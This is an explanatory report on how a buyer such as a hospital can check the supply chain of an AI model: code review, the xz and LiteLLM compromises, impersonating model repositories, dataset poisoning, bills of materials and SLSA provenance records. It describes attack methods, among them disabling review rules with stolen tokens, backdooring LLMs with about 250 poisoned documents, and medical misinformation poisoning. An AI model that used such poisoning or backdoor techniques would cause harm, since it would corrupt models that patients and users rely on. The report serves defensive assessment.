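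The picture is much worse if only one change matters.

| Unreviewed changes among 4,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one | Chance for a sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 32% | 76% |
| 10 | 54% | 94% |
| 40 | 96% | Over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of including a single malicious change, the assessor would need to check 3,800 of the 4,000 changes. A clean sample of 300 is good evidence that the team usually reviews its code, but very weak evidence that nobody slipped in a malicious change. These figures apply only if the assessor chose the changes at random, not if the vendor picked them.

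Hosting platforms store the author and approvers of each change as data, so a short program can compare them for all 4,000 changes, and the assessor often doesn't need to sample. The assessor can then spend the time reading changes, and should start with those to data filters and release scripts and any that were merged while a rule was off.

### Whether the review was any good

An approval record can show that two people agreed to a change, but not that either understood it. The record looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on the change or a few seconds. SLSA recommends that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code, but it doesn't require this, and a platform can't verify it anyway.

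Researchers have measured how much reviewers miss by giving them code with known flaws. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The developers found 2.3 on average. No one found all seven, about a fifth found none, and more experienced developers didn't reliably do better.

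Later experiments suggest that reviewers miss vulnerabilities partly because they are not looking for them. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested 146 participants on a common and fairly simple flaw. Many who missed it at first found it after being warned that it was there, but 60 still could not. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants code to review and asked some of them to concentrate on security. The researchers estimated that this request alone made participants eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. A security checklist brought no significant further gain.

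These participants reviewed unfamiliar code for an experiment, and a team that knows its own training script may do better. But the flaws resembled honest mistakes, and a deliberate backdoor should be harder to find because whoever plants it will try to make it look like ordinary code.

The detection rate also weakens the sampling result. If an assessor recognizes a third of the malicious changes they read, roughly the rate in the 2013 study, they have about a 2.5% chance of catching the only malicious change among 4,000 by reading a sample of 300. Two-party review has the same weakness, because it counts the author as one of the two parties. If the author is the attacker, only one other person has a chance to catch the change before it reaches the model.

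AI reviewers might improve these odds. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 experts review programs with or without an AI-generated review. With one, they found more low-severity problems but no additional high-severity ones, and they saved no time. They also tended to focus on the code the AI had flagged and to search less elsewhere. Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested GitHub Copilot's review feature on code with labeled vulnerabilities and found that it often missed serious ones and commented mostly on style and typing errors. Models have improved a great deal since, so neither result is a fair estimate of what an AI reviewer can find now. The reviewers' tendency to focus on flagged code is more likely to persist, since it depends on human habits.

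An assessor can get some evidence of the quality of review from the records, such as reviewers' questions, changes the author made in response, and proposals the team rejected. If the vendor's engineers approve 2,000-line changes within a minute and haven't asked for a correction in six months, the second approval is a formality. As a stronger test, the vendor's management can plant a few harmless faults in submitted changes without telling the reviewers, then report how many they caught.

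### xz: when the trusted person is the attacker

On March 29, 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, reported a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. He had noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained code that could let the holder of a particular secret key run commands on some of the affected machines.

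The person responsible used the name Jia Tan and had contributed useful work for more than two years. The project depended largely on one overworked volunteer, who gradually gave Jia Tan permission to change the code and publish releases. Jia Tan then hid the backdoor in two compressed files that looked like test data. The instructions that unpacked them and built them into the program were in the download package for each release but not in the public repository.

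Two-party review would have made this harder, because someone else would have had to accept the test files. But the review might well have failed, since the files were binary and a reviewer would have expected test data for a compression tool to look like nonsense. The final piece never went through the repository, so no review of the repository could have caught it. The same trick would work with a model if a developer added a file to the release bundle after the last review.

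The case also shows a limit in the definition of a trusted person, because the organization decides whom to trust and Jia Tan had earned that trust. An assessor can ask how many people may approve changes, how the developer established who they are, and whether the same two people always approve each other's work.

### LiteLLM: two approvals and one attacker

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call many companies' language models through one interface. It has about 23 million downloads a week, according to the security firm Socket, cited in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). On October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's release system published version 1.107.0 with malware that stole passwords and keys.

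Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, summarized the first reports that hackers had used stolen tokens to push and approve malicious packages. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Later that day, the company published a fuller account with details that matter for judging two-party review.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May 27, when an employee accidentally published the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. The company noticed and overwrote the file but never revoked the key. On October 10, the attacker used it to enter the platform and found a token belonging to an owner of the company's GitHub organization. The token gave control of every repository. GitHub treats such tokens as having already passed two-factor authentication, so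 it didn't require a second factor even for sensitive actions.

The attacker then ran automated jobs in the company's repositories to collect more secrets, and obtained two engineers' tokens. Socket independently found traces of this. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) dates the jobs to 11 days before the release.

Next the attacker tried to change the release code so that it would fetch the package from a different repository. The review rule blocked the change at first because the attacker could not get it approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pushed the change without approval.

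A release needed approval from a second account before it could be published. Normally one engineer started the release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, approved it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax the rule anyway, and they believe the attacker used separate accounts to avoid attention in the logs.

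The early summary described the release correctly but was misleading about the code. Two accounts approved the release, as the rule required, but one attacker controlled both. The code change had no valid approval. An assessor who checked only for two names on the release would have missed both problems.

LiteLLM says that its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so it carried the company's signature. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the official revision for version 1.107.0 on GitHub did not contain the malware. But the build record for one of the packages gave the source as `Berri-AI/litellm`, while the real repository is `BerriAI/litellm`. A user who automatically compared the recorded source with the expected one could have detected the extra hyphen and rejected the package.

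SLSA's procedure for checking a summary assumes that an attacker cannot subvert the controls that the developer sets and the platform enforces, but an attacker did so at LiteLLM. SLSA doesn't yet forbid the kind of token that made this possible, though it lists a ban among its future considerations. Until SLSA bans such tokens, an assessor should ask whether one administrator, acting alone, can switch off review, and whether anyone outside the administrators' control gets an alert when that happens. Approvals should also require something that a thief can't copy from a log or a settings file, such as a physical security key that the reviewer touches each time.

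The developer should also send its logs to a separate system. LiteLLM initially said that the attacker used a third engineer's account to delete records of the release, Help Net Security reported. The company later warned that parts of its early updates were wrong, but the precaution takes little effort and makes sense even if this detail was wrong.

### When AI writes most of the code

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. Such figures do not measure how many people read the code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated over a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. Level 4 requires two people, so one engineer accepting AI-written code does not meet it.

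The wording settles most of the common arrangements.

| Who submits the change | Who approves it | Two trusted people? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer, with code that an AI wrote | Another engineer | Yes |
| An AI agent, from its own account | Two engineers | Yes |
| An AI agent, from its own account | The engineer who gave it the task | No |
| An engineer | An AI reviewer | No |

An AI reviewer can't be the second party because a trusted person must be human. However, a vendor might use the exception for trusted robots to let its coding agent merge changes without review and still describe the repository as Level 4. SLSA's examples of trusted robots are bots with narrow jobs, such as moving code between repositories. An assessor should not accept the exception for an agent that writes whatever an engineer requests, because that engineer largely determines what it produces.

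There is a reasonable case for changing the definition. Human reviewers have to keep up with the extra code that AI tools produce, and a tired engineer who approves everything adds little. An AI reviewer will check a 3,000-line change as thoroughly as a short one, at any hour. It may also find flaws that most human reviewers miss.

But the second approval is also meant to prevent any one person from changing the code alone. An engineer who can edit the AI reviewer's instructions controls both approvals. Even without that access, an engineer could resubmit variations of a malicious change until one passed, or mislead the reviewer with comments in the code. A model that reviews its own code may also miss a mistake for the same reason it made it.

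For now, developers can get most of the benefit by adding an AI review to the two human ones. The platform can enforce the AI review at Level 3 like any other automated check, and the vendor could report it under a name such as `ORG_SOURCE_AI_REVIEW`. The assessor would then ask which model performs the review, who can change its instructions, and how often it has blocked a change.

Coding agents also need their own accounts and tokens, and an assessor should check what those permit. LiteLLM's attacker found the owner's token on a platform where agents just proposed changes to code. The agents needed only permission to submit proposals, but the company had given the platform a token that could switch off every rule in the organization.

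## Do the components come from trusted sources?

The hospital depends mostly on work the vendor didn't do. The libraries, the base model and the data came from outside, so the vendor's code review wouldn't cover them even if two engineers had read every line the vendor wrote. For each component, the assessor needs to know who supplied it, which exact version the vendor chose, and whether that version went into the model.

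### Software libraries

Python developers get most of their libraries from PyPI, the Python Package Index. On PyPI, only accounts that a package's owners have authorized can publish under its name. A project that asks for `litellm` without a version gets the newest release on the day of installation. Developers can pin the package instead, which means fixing the version in advance, and the strictest form of pinning includes a hash (shortened here):

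`litellm==1.82.6 --hash=sha256:164a3ef3e19f309e…`

The installer rejects a downloaded file if its hash differs from the expected one. It also has a mode that requires a hash for every package, including those that other packages bring in. Without this mode, the vendor might pin the 30 libraries its engineers chose while several hundred others could still change.

The file that lists these pins, called a lock file, shows what the vendor intended to install. To find out what the vendor actually installed, the assessor needs the environment where training ran. Many teams train inside a container, which bundles a program with all its supporting software. If the vendor kept the container image, the assessor can list the libraries in it, download fresh copies of the same versions and compare the files. If the vendor trained on a rented machine that no longer exists, the assessor has only the installation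 log. The log is still worth reading because engineers often add a package by hand to fix a problem, and that package won't appear in the lock file.

### Two LiteLLM releases with no source behind them

LiteLLM was compromised twice in 2026. In March, attackers bypassed the company's release system and published two malicious versions. In October, an attacker took over the release system itself.

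The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces Trivy's own compromise to an automated GitHub workflow that an attacker abused. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), a group known as TeamPCP released a poisoned version of Trivy on March 19. The group also poisoned 75 of the 76 version tags of the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's automated jobs. A tag can be moved from one revision to another, so projects that had pinned the add-on by tag could receive the attackers' code without changing anything, while projects that had pinned it by revision hash would have kept the old code.

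LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy at all. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes two further mistakes. Every step of the build ran in one shared environment, and that environment held the permanent credentials for publishing releases. When the build system ran the poisoned scanner, the scanner could read those credentials.

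On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* explains that the malware in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the infected file, while 1.82.8 added a startup file that ran it whenever Python started. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and server login keys. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026), the attack was discovered because the package crashed inside a code editor.

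The attack did a lot of damage in forty minutes. Help Net Security reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock analyzed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains.

The malicious `litellm` package had the right name, was on the official index, and came from an account with permission to publish it, so a user who checked the name would have found nothing wrong. But The Decoder notes that the official GitHub repository had no matching release, and researchers at Endor Labs found that the source there didn't contain the malicious code. Anyone who compared the package with the source would have seen the difference. LiteLLM later made this comparison for earlier versions, and its *Security Update* (2026) lists 20 PyPI releases, each with its hash and matching source revision. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from Mozilla.ai,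 which makes a competing library, advises users to unzip the package and compare it with the tagged source themselves.

LiteLLM says its official container image was unaffected because its dependencies were pinned. But pinning only stops later changes, and a developer who chose and pinned 1.82.7 that morning would have installed the malware every time. Dholakia and Jaff therefore plan to wait for a set period before adopting new versions of the packages they use. A three-day wait would have avoided the March releases and the October release, which was on PyPI for less than two hours. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions. Waiting works only if someone else installs the new version first and notices the problem.

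Trusted publishing protects PyPI packages less than its supporters suggest. PyPI accepts releases from a named automated workflow that receives a short-lived credential each time, so there is no permanent password to steal. The Mozilla.ai guide claims that a compromised developer account therefore can't be used to publish a malicious package. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the March attack, according to IT-Administrator, and in October an attacker with stolen developer tokens changed the workflow and approved the release. Trusted publishing would have stopped the March attack as it was carried out, but developers still have to protect the workflow itself.

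Attackers have also published malicious versions of other genuine packages. One was version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the official library of the French AI company Mistral, published in May 2026. LiteLLM reports that it was part of a campaign that hit more than 170 packages.

### Base models and borrowed names

On Hugging Face, a model's address is an account name and a model name, such as `big-lab/base-8b`. Each model has a git repository, so the vendor can pin it by revision hash. The common loading libraries accept this hash as a `revision` setting, but by default they fetch the newest revision. The vendor should record the address, the revision and the hash of every weight file. The assessor can then download that revision, hash the files and compare the hashes with those the training system recorded when it loaded them. The vendor should also keep its own copy in case the laboratory deletes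 the model.

None of this helps if the vendor picked the wrong repository. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word. The repository's instructions told users to run a script that installed a password stealer. It got more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and although HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, they made it one of the top trending repositories on the hub. An assessor should therefore give popularity little weight. It's safer to start from the developer's website and follow its link to the hub.

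A malicious model uploaded under an abandoned account name is harder to notice because the address is correct. *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that after a Hugging Face user deletes an account, somebody else can register the name and upload a different model under the old address. Any program that still uses the address will download the new model. Unit 42 did this with names that still appeared in the model catalogs of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and ran its own code on the machines where those services deployed the models.

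Pinning by revision hash stops this attack, because the new owner's repository doesn't contain the old revision and the download fails. Checking who owns the account now, and since when, also helps. The imitation and the reused account both belonged to someone other than the developer users expected, so a careful identity check can expose both. It would not have revealed the LiteLLM attack in March, because the attackers were publishing through the real developer's account.

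### Datasets

A dataset can be a repository on a hub, a set of exports from a clinic's records, or a list of web links, which is the least reliable of the three. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some web domains in popular image datasets had expired. Anyone who bought those domains could choose what later users of the list would download. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of 400 million links. Checking the list's hash would not have revealed the change, because the links would have stayed the same.

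A developer can avoid this by hashing every item when first collecting it and rejecting any later copy whose hash differs. This check also rejects harmless changes, such as an image that a website has compressed again, so the developer loses some good data. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that even without an attacker, a data supplier can change how it cleans its data without issuing a new version. They describe tools such as DVC and lakeFS that save a fixed snapshot of a dataset, which developers can reference in a training run.

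For the hospital's vendor, the manifest that the Coalition for Secure AI recommends could list each clinic's export with its date, number of reports and hash. A hash of the whole manifest would then identify the dataset. If a patient later withdraws consent, the vendor deletes the report and the hash changes, so the vendor should keep the old manifest and note which record it removed. To check that the vendor trained on this version, the assessor hashes the saved snapshot and compares the result with the training record. The number of examples in the training log should match too. For evidence that the vendor can't produce by itself, the assessor can also ask each clinic for the hash of the file it sent, which would reveal any change made after the file left the clinic.

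The vendor can't publish patients' reports for outsiders to inspect. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) explore how developers could use Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software, to prove properties of their training data.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

A matching hash doesn't rule out poisoning that happened before anyone recorded the hash. Researchers long assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

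They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. These documents were meant to make the model produce nonsense when the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents didn't work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

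Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for much larger models or more complicated backdoors. But they found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data.

In an experiment closer to the hospital's situation, Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). The model became more likely to give harmful medical answers but still scored as well as a clean model on standard medical tests.

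These results show that sampling is a poor way to look for sabotage in a large dataset. If the 13-billion-parameter model's training text consisted of documents of about 1,000 words or word fragments each, it would contain roughly 260 million of them, and about one in a million would be poisoned. A random sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 1% chance of including a poisoned one. For a 95% chance, a reviewer would have to read about 3 million.

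Random sampling is much more likely to find false labels in the vendor's fine-tuning data. If 250 of 30,000 radiology reports had false labels, a random sample of 360 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The person checking the sample would still have to recognize it, and one wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake. A second radiologist should therefore label the sample without seeing the original labels, so the assessor can compare the two sets.

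For large datasets, software can search every document for signs of known attacks, such as a rare phrase that keeps appearing before nonsense, but it won't find poisoned data that looks like good data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that data can pass on a model's preference without mentioning it. A model that had been given a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. This worked when both models started from the same base model or a closely matched one. If the vendor uses reports that another model wrote, the assessor should ask which model wrote them and where it came from, because reading the reports may not reveal a problem.

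### Bills of materials for AI

The vendor can list all these identifiers in a bill of materials. Most bills of materials use one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX, which were first used to list ordinary software and now have fields for models and data. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum elements that a bill of materials for AI should contain in either format.

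| What the assessor wants to know | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 | G7 minimum elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the model? | `supplier` | `suppliedBy` | Model producer |
| Which exact file is it? | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` | Model hash value and algorithm |
| Which model did it start from? | `pedigree`, under `ancestors` | A `descendantOf` link | Part of the model description |
| Which data trained it? | `datasets`, in the model card | A `trainedOn` link | A group of ten dataset elements |

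A short CycloneDX entry for the hospital's model might look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "radiology-triage",
  "version": "2.1-4bit",
  "supplier": { "name": "Example Vendor" },
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..." }],
  "pedigree": { "ancestors": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "big-lab/base-8b",
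    "version": "4e1d...",
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b07a..." }]
  }]},
  "modelCard": { "modelParameters": {
    "task": "text-classification",
    "datasets": [{ "ref": "radiology-reports-2026-02" }]
  }}
}
```

The first hash belongs to the quantized file that the hospital received. The `ancestors` entry gives the base model's address, its revision and the hash of its weights. The `ref` points to a separate entry for the dataset, which should have its own hash and the names of the clinics.

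The G7 list has 50 voluntary elements in seven groups, which cover models, datasets, the list itself, the whole system, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. For each dataset, the list should record where the data came from and how it was collected, processed and labeled. The list is weaker on base models. It puts a model's ancestry in a general description, along with the model's limitations and intended use, so a vendor could name the base model but leave out its hash. If whoever compiles the list has no access to the model file, the hash field should read "unknown". That will be the usual entry for a closed model that customers use over the internet.

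The newest general guidance is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency published in July with partners in other countries. It covers all software, including AI, and adds a hash for each component, a signature by the list's author, and a note of when in development the author made the list. The note helps an assessor because a list made before the build can't include anything that engineers installed later.

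A bill of materials is a claim by its author, and a signature shows only who made the claim. If the hash in the vendor's list matches the delivered file, the hospital knows that the list refers to that file. It can check the software entries by scanning the delivered bundle with its own tool and comparing the results. This doesn't work for the base model, because fine-tuning changed the weights and the original hash can't be recovered from the new file. The entries for the base model and the datasets can be no more accurate than the training record they were based on.

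Public hubs are a poor source of information for such a list. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that most of the widely downloaded models had one. About three quarters of the cards described the training, but fewer than one in five had anything in the limitations section, and the evaluation section was filled in no more often.

Documentation also gets worse as models pass from one developer to the next. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that derived models tended to have shorter model cards with more template text. Many also carried licenses that broke the terms of the model they came from.

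Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets for the Data Provenance Initiative. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the license entries were missing and more than half contained errors. Licenses are easier to check than ancestry because the original terms are usually public. There is therefore little reason to expect the ancestry fields to be more accurate. A vendor that copies its bill of materials from these sites will also copy their mistakes.

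### What makes a source trusted?

"Trusted" can mean that the assessor knows who the supplier is, that the supplier has a good record, that a court could hold it responsible, or that it comes from an acceptable country. A supplier can meet one of these tests and fail another.

A known identity protects against impostors, but requiring legal names would rule out much open-source software, because its maintainers often use pseudonyms. A good record is useful evidence of competence but weaker evidence of honesty, because an attacker can build one, as Jia Tan did with xz. A good record also doesn't rule out a later compromise, and LiteLLM's would have looked fine on March 23, before it was compromised.

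Legal accountability gives the supplier a reason to be careful and the hospital someone to sue. Volunteers who give their code away usually disclaim all liability, and so do most licenses for open models. The hospital can still make the vendor responsible for everything it delivers, including other people's components. Legal accountability is probably the most useful of the four for a buyer, because the vendor then has to pay if it chooses components badly. It doesn't help the hospital detect tampering, and a small vendor may not be able to pay much.

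National origin is the most disputed test. The best argument for it is that nobody can read a model's weights, so it matters who could force the developer to change them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support state intelligence work, and a Chinese laboratory could hardly refuse such an order or tell its customers about it. A foreign buyer would also struggle to sue. A buyer with few specialists can apply the test quickly, whereas looking for a backdoor takes a lot of work and may turn up nothing.

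Origin can also affect a model without any sabotage. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was up to 50% more likely to write insecure code when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike didn't conclude that anyone had intended this, and suggested it might be a side effect of training.

The main argument against testing whether a supplier is domestic is that the test would have missed most of the known attacks. Intruders reached customers through SolarWinds and LiteLLM, which are both American companies. A buyer who trusts domestic suppliers more will check less carefully for attacks like these.

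It can also be hard to say where a model comes from. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-70B by further training a model from the American company Meta. Perplexity, also American, released R1 1776, its own version of DeepSeek-R1. A rule that excluded Chinese models based only on their last developer would accept Perplexity's model and reject DeepSeek's, although any backdoor in the original DeepSeek-R1 weights might have survived in Perplexity's version.

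An origin rule can also leave the buyer with less evidence. The hospital can hash an open Chinese model, run it on a server with no internet connection and test it for as long as it likes. With a closed American model, it would mostly have to rely on the provider's claims. Running the open model offline would keep patient data inside the hospital, though a backdoor could still make the model mark urgent reports as routine.

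Origin is more useful for deciding how much evidence to demand than for accepting or rejecting a component. An assessor who considers origin should check it for every ancestor in the bill of materials. A hospital choosing a base model for radiology could reasonably refuse one whose developer answers to a hostile government, since no available test can rule out a backdoor. It should then ask the developer of the domestic replacement for the same hashes and training records it would require from a foreign developer.

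## Was the model trained the way the developer says?

The hospital can now identify the training script, the reports and the base model by their hashes, but it doesn't know whether the vendor made the delivered model from them. An engineer could have started from another base model, mixed in a second dataset or edited the weights after training, and every entry in the bill of materials would still describe a genuine component. To link these components to the delivered model, the assessor needs a record of the training run, preferably one that the engineer who ran it could not have written.

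SLSA's Build track grades such records from Level 0 to Level 3. It was designed for ordinary software, where a build turns source code into a finished program. But SLSA allows any artifact as the output, so a fine-tuning run can count as a build that produces weights.

### What each Build level adds

The track treats a build as a job that a customer runs on a platform. The customer chooses the code and the settings. The platform's control plane, which customers can't change, fetches the inputs, prepares a machine and starts the job. From Level 2 upwards it also writes the provenance record.

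| Level | What it adds | Whom it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nobody |
| 1 | An automatic record of how the job ran, which may lack a signature | Nobody who is trying, though it catches mistakes such as training from the wrong branch |
| 2 | A hosted platform that writes and signs the record | Someone who changes the weights or the record after the run |
| 3 | Isolated runs, and a signing key that customers' code can't reach | Someone with a stolen password, a rogue engineer or another customer who tampers with the run while it is going on |

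At Level 1, the vendor's engineer could rewrite the record in a text editor. At Level 2, an intruder who swaps the weights on the download server can't produce a signed record that matches them. But at this level SLSA sets no minimum strength for the controls that keep customers from tampering with the record, and it says an attack may be easy. Level 2 is meant to deter people with something to lose, such as an employee who could be fired.

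At Level 3, each training run gets a fresh machine, so an earlier job can't leave anything behind on it. Runs also can't plant false files in a cache that other runs use. Training teams often cache a prepared copy of a dataset to save time, and without this rule somebody could use an experimental job to change the cached copy while leaving the original dataset untouched.

Even Level 3 doesn't protect against the platform's own administrators, who may be able to read the signing key or log in to a machine during a run. SLSA leaves assessors to decide which platforms to trust. It suggests asking roughly how many employees have this access and what controls, such as two-person approval or audit logs, prevent or detect abuse.

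### A record of one fine-tuning run

A provenance record for the vendor's run on March 10 might look like this, with invented names, shortened hashes and some standard fields left out:

```json
{
  "subject": [{ "name": "radiology-triage-2.1",
                "digest": { "sha256": "6c8e..." } }],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "example-cloud:fine-tuning-v2",
      "externalParameters": {
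        "repository": "example-vendor/triage-training",
        "ref": "refs/heads/main",
        "config": "configs/release.yaml"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "training code", "digest": { "gitCommit": "a41f..." } },
        { "name": "big-lab/base-8b", "digest": { "sha256": "b07a..." } },
        { "name": "radiology-reports-2026-02", "digest": { "sha256": "e3d9..." } },
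        { "name": "training container", "digest": { "sha256": "57c2..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "example-cloud:managed-training" },
      "metadata": { "startedOn": "2026-03-10T09:02:00Z",
                    "finishedOn": "2026-03-10T09:31:00Z" },
      "byproducts": [{ "name": "training log", "digest": { "sha256": "08bb..." } }]
    }
  }
}
```

The `subject` is the output, here the fine-tuned weights before quantization. Its hash therefore differs from the hash of the hospital's file, and the conversion needs its own record that lists `6c8e...` among the inputs. The `builder` field identifies the platform, which SLSA defines to include all the hardware, software and people the assessor must trust to run the job and record it faithfully. The `buildType` field specifies how to read the parameters.

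The `externalParameters` are the vendor's choices. At Level 3 this list has to be complete, so that nobody outside the platform can influence the run in any other way. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, isn't listed because it is in the configuration file, and the revision hash of the code fixes that file's contents. SLSA recommends this arrangement because a short list of parameters is easier to check.

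The `resolvedDependencies` field lists the code, base model, data and container. This is the most important part of the record for a model, yet even at Level 3 SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness. A vendor could leave out the dataset and still claim that level. The hospital's contract should therefore require an entry with a hash for every dataset and model used in the training run.

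A signed record also doesn't prove that any training took place. SLSA lets the customer's own code report the output hash, and Level 3 doesn't require the platform to cut the job off from the network. A ten-line script could download finished weights and save them under the expected name, and the platform would sign an accurate record of that job. Somebody has to read the script to know that it trains a model.

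The timestamps allow a rough check. If the 30,000 reports average 500 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and the script goes through them three times, the model trains on 45 million tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters would need roughly 2 × 10^18 operations in total. Eight NVIDIA H100 processors working at 40% of their rated speed would take about 11 minutes, so 29 minutes including loading and saving is plausible, but 40 seconds would not be. A dishonest vendor could still add a delay to the script to make the run time plausible.

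### Comparing the record with expectations

To check the record, the hospital or its assessor would:

1. List the platforms it trusts and up to which level, as for a source verification summary.
2. Verify the signature, and confirm that this signer may sign for this platform.
3. Check that the hash in `subject` matches the weights, in this case the ones that the conversion record gives as its input.
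4. Compare the platform, the build type, the repository and the other external parameters with the values it expects, and reject any parameter it doesn't recognize.
5. Repeat the process for the inputs that have records of their own.

The hospital needs to decide what it expects to find in the record before looking at it. Otherwise it will probably accept any repository name that looks reasonable. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the wrong repository's name differed from the real one by a single hyphen.

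The vendor can supply the expected values through a channel that an intruder on its download server doesn't control, such as the contract. SLSA also allows trust on first use, in which the verifier accepts the first version and investigates any differences in later ones. This doesn't check the first model the hospital receives, but it would flag a May update that came from a different base model.

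SLSA's minimum comparison covers the platform, the source repository, the build type and the external parameters, but checking dependencies is optional. This gap matters more for models than for most software. A verifier that did only the minimum could accept a model trained on the wrong reports, provided the script came from the right repository. The hospital should add the hashes of the base model and the dataset to its list of expected values.

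A level also applies only to one build, not to its inputs, so the vendor's fine-tuning could reach Level 3 even if the laboratory behind the base model kept no records. SLSA works this way because otherwise no producer could reach a level until all its suppliers had. But the label can mislead. If the vendor trained the model on an engineer's laptop and then quantized it on a Level 3 platform, it could truthfully call the delivered file a Level 3 artifact. The hospital should therefore ask which steps the level covers.

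### Where training fits the model badly

The vendor's run took half an hour, but a laboratory may train a large base model for weeks on thousands of processors, restarting from saved checkpoints when hardware fails. SLSA Level 3 requires that one build can't influence the environment of the next, but a restarted run depends on the previous one by design. SLSA has no special rules for restarts. The cleanest solution is probably to count each stretch between restarts as a separate build and list its starting checkpoint as an input. A run with 40 restarts would then have 41 records, and the assessor would check that each record's output hash appears as an input in the next. If two hashes don't match, somebody may have changed the weights in between.

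Engineers also intervene by hand. When training becomes unstable, they may lower the learning rate, skip some data or return to an earlier checkpoint. At Level 3, the platform can't allow remote intervention unless it lists every interaction in the external parameters. An engineer who can log in to the training machines and change settings breaks this condition. A laboratory could instead stop the run, commit the new setting to its repository and resume training, but that leaves an expensive cluster idle. Many teams will prefer to keep a log of interventions, in which case the assessor depends on them to log everything.

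Training usually has several stages. After learning from general text, a model may be fine-tuned on examples, trained against a reward function and quantized, often on different systems. Each stage needs a record that lists its inputs, including any other model that scored answers or wrote training examples.

The most serious mismatch is that SLSA trusts a platform's administrators but not its customers, and a laboratory that trains on its own cluster is both. SLSA's Level 3 controls are still valuable there because they can stop a rogue researcher from forging a record, but the laboratory's management could order the administrators to produce any record it liked. SLSA lets a platform's operator assess itself or hire an outside auditor, and when the laboratory is the operator, only the auditor's assessment adds much assurance.

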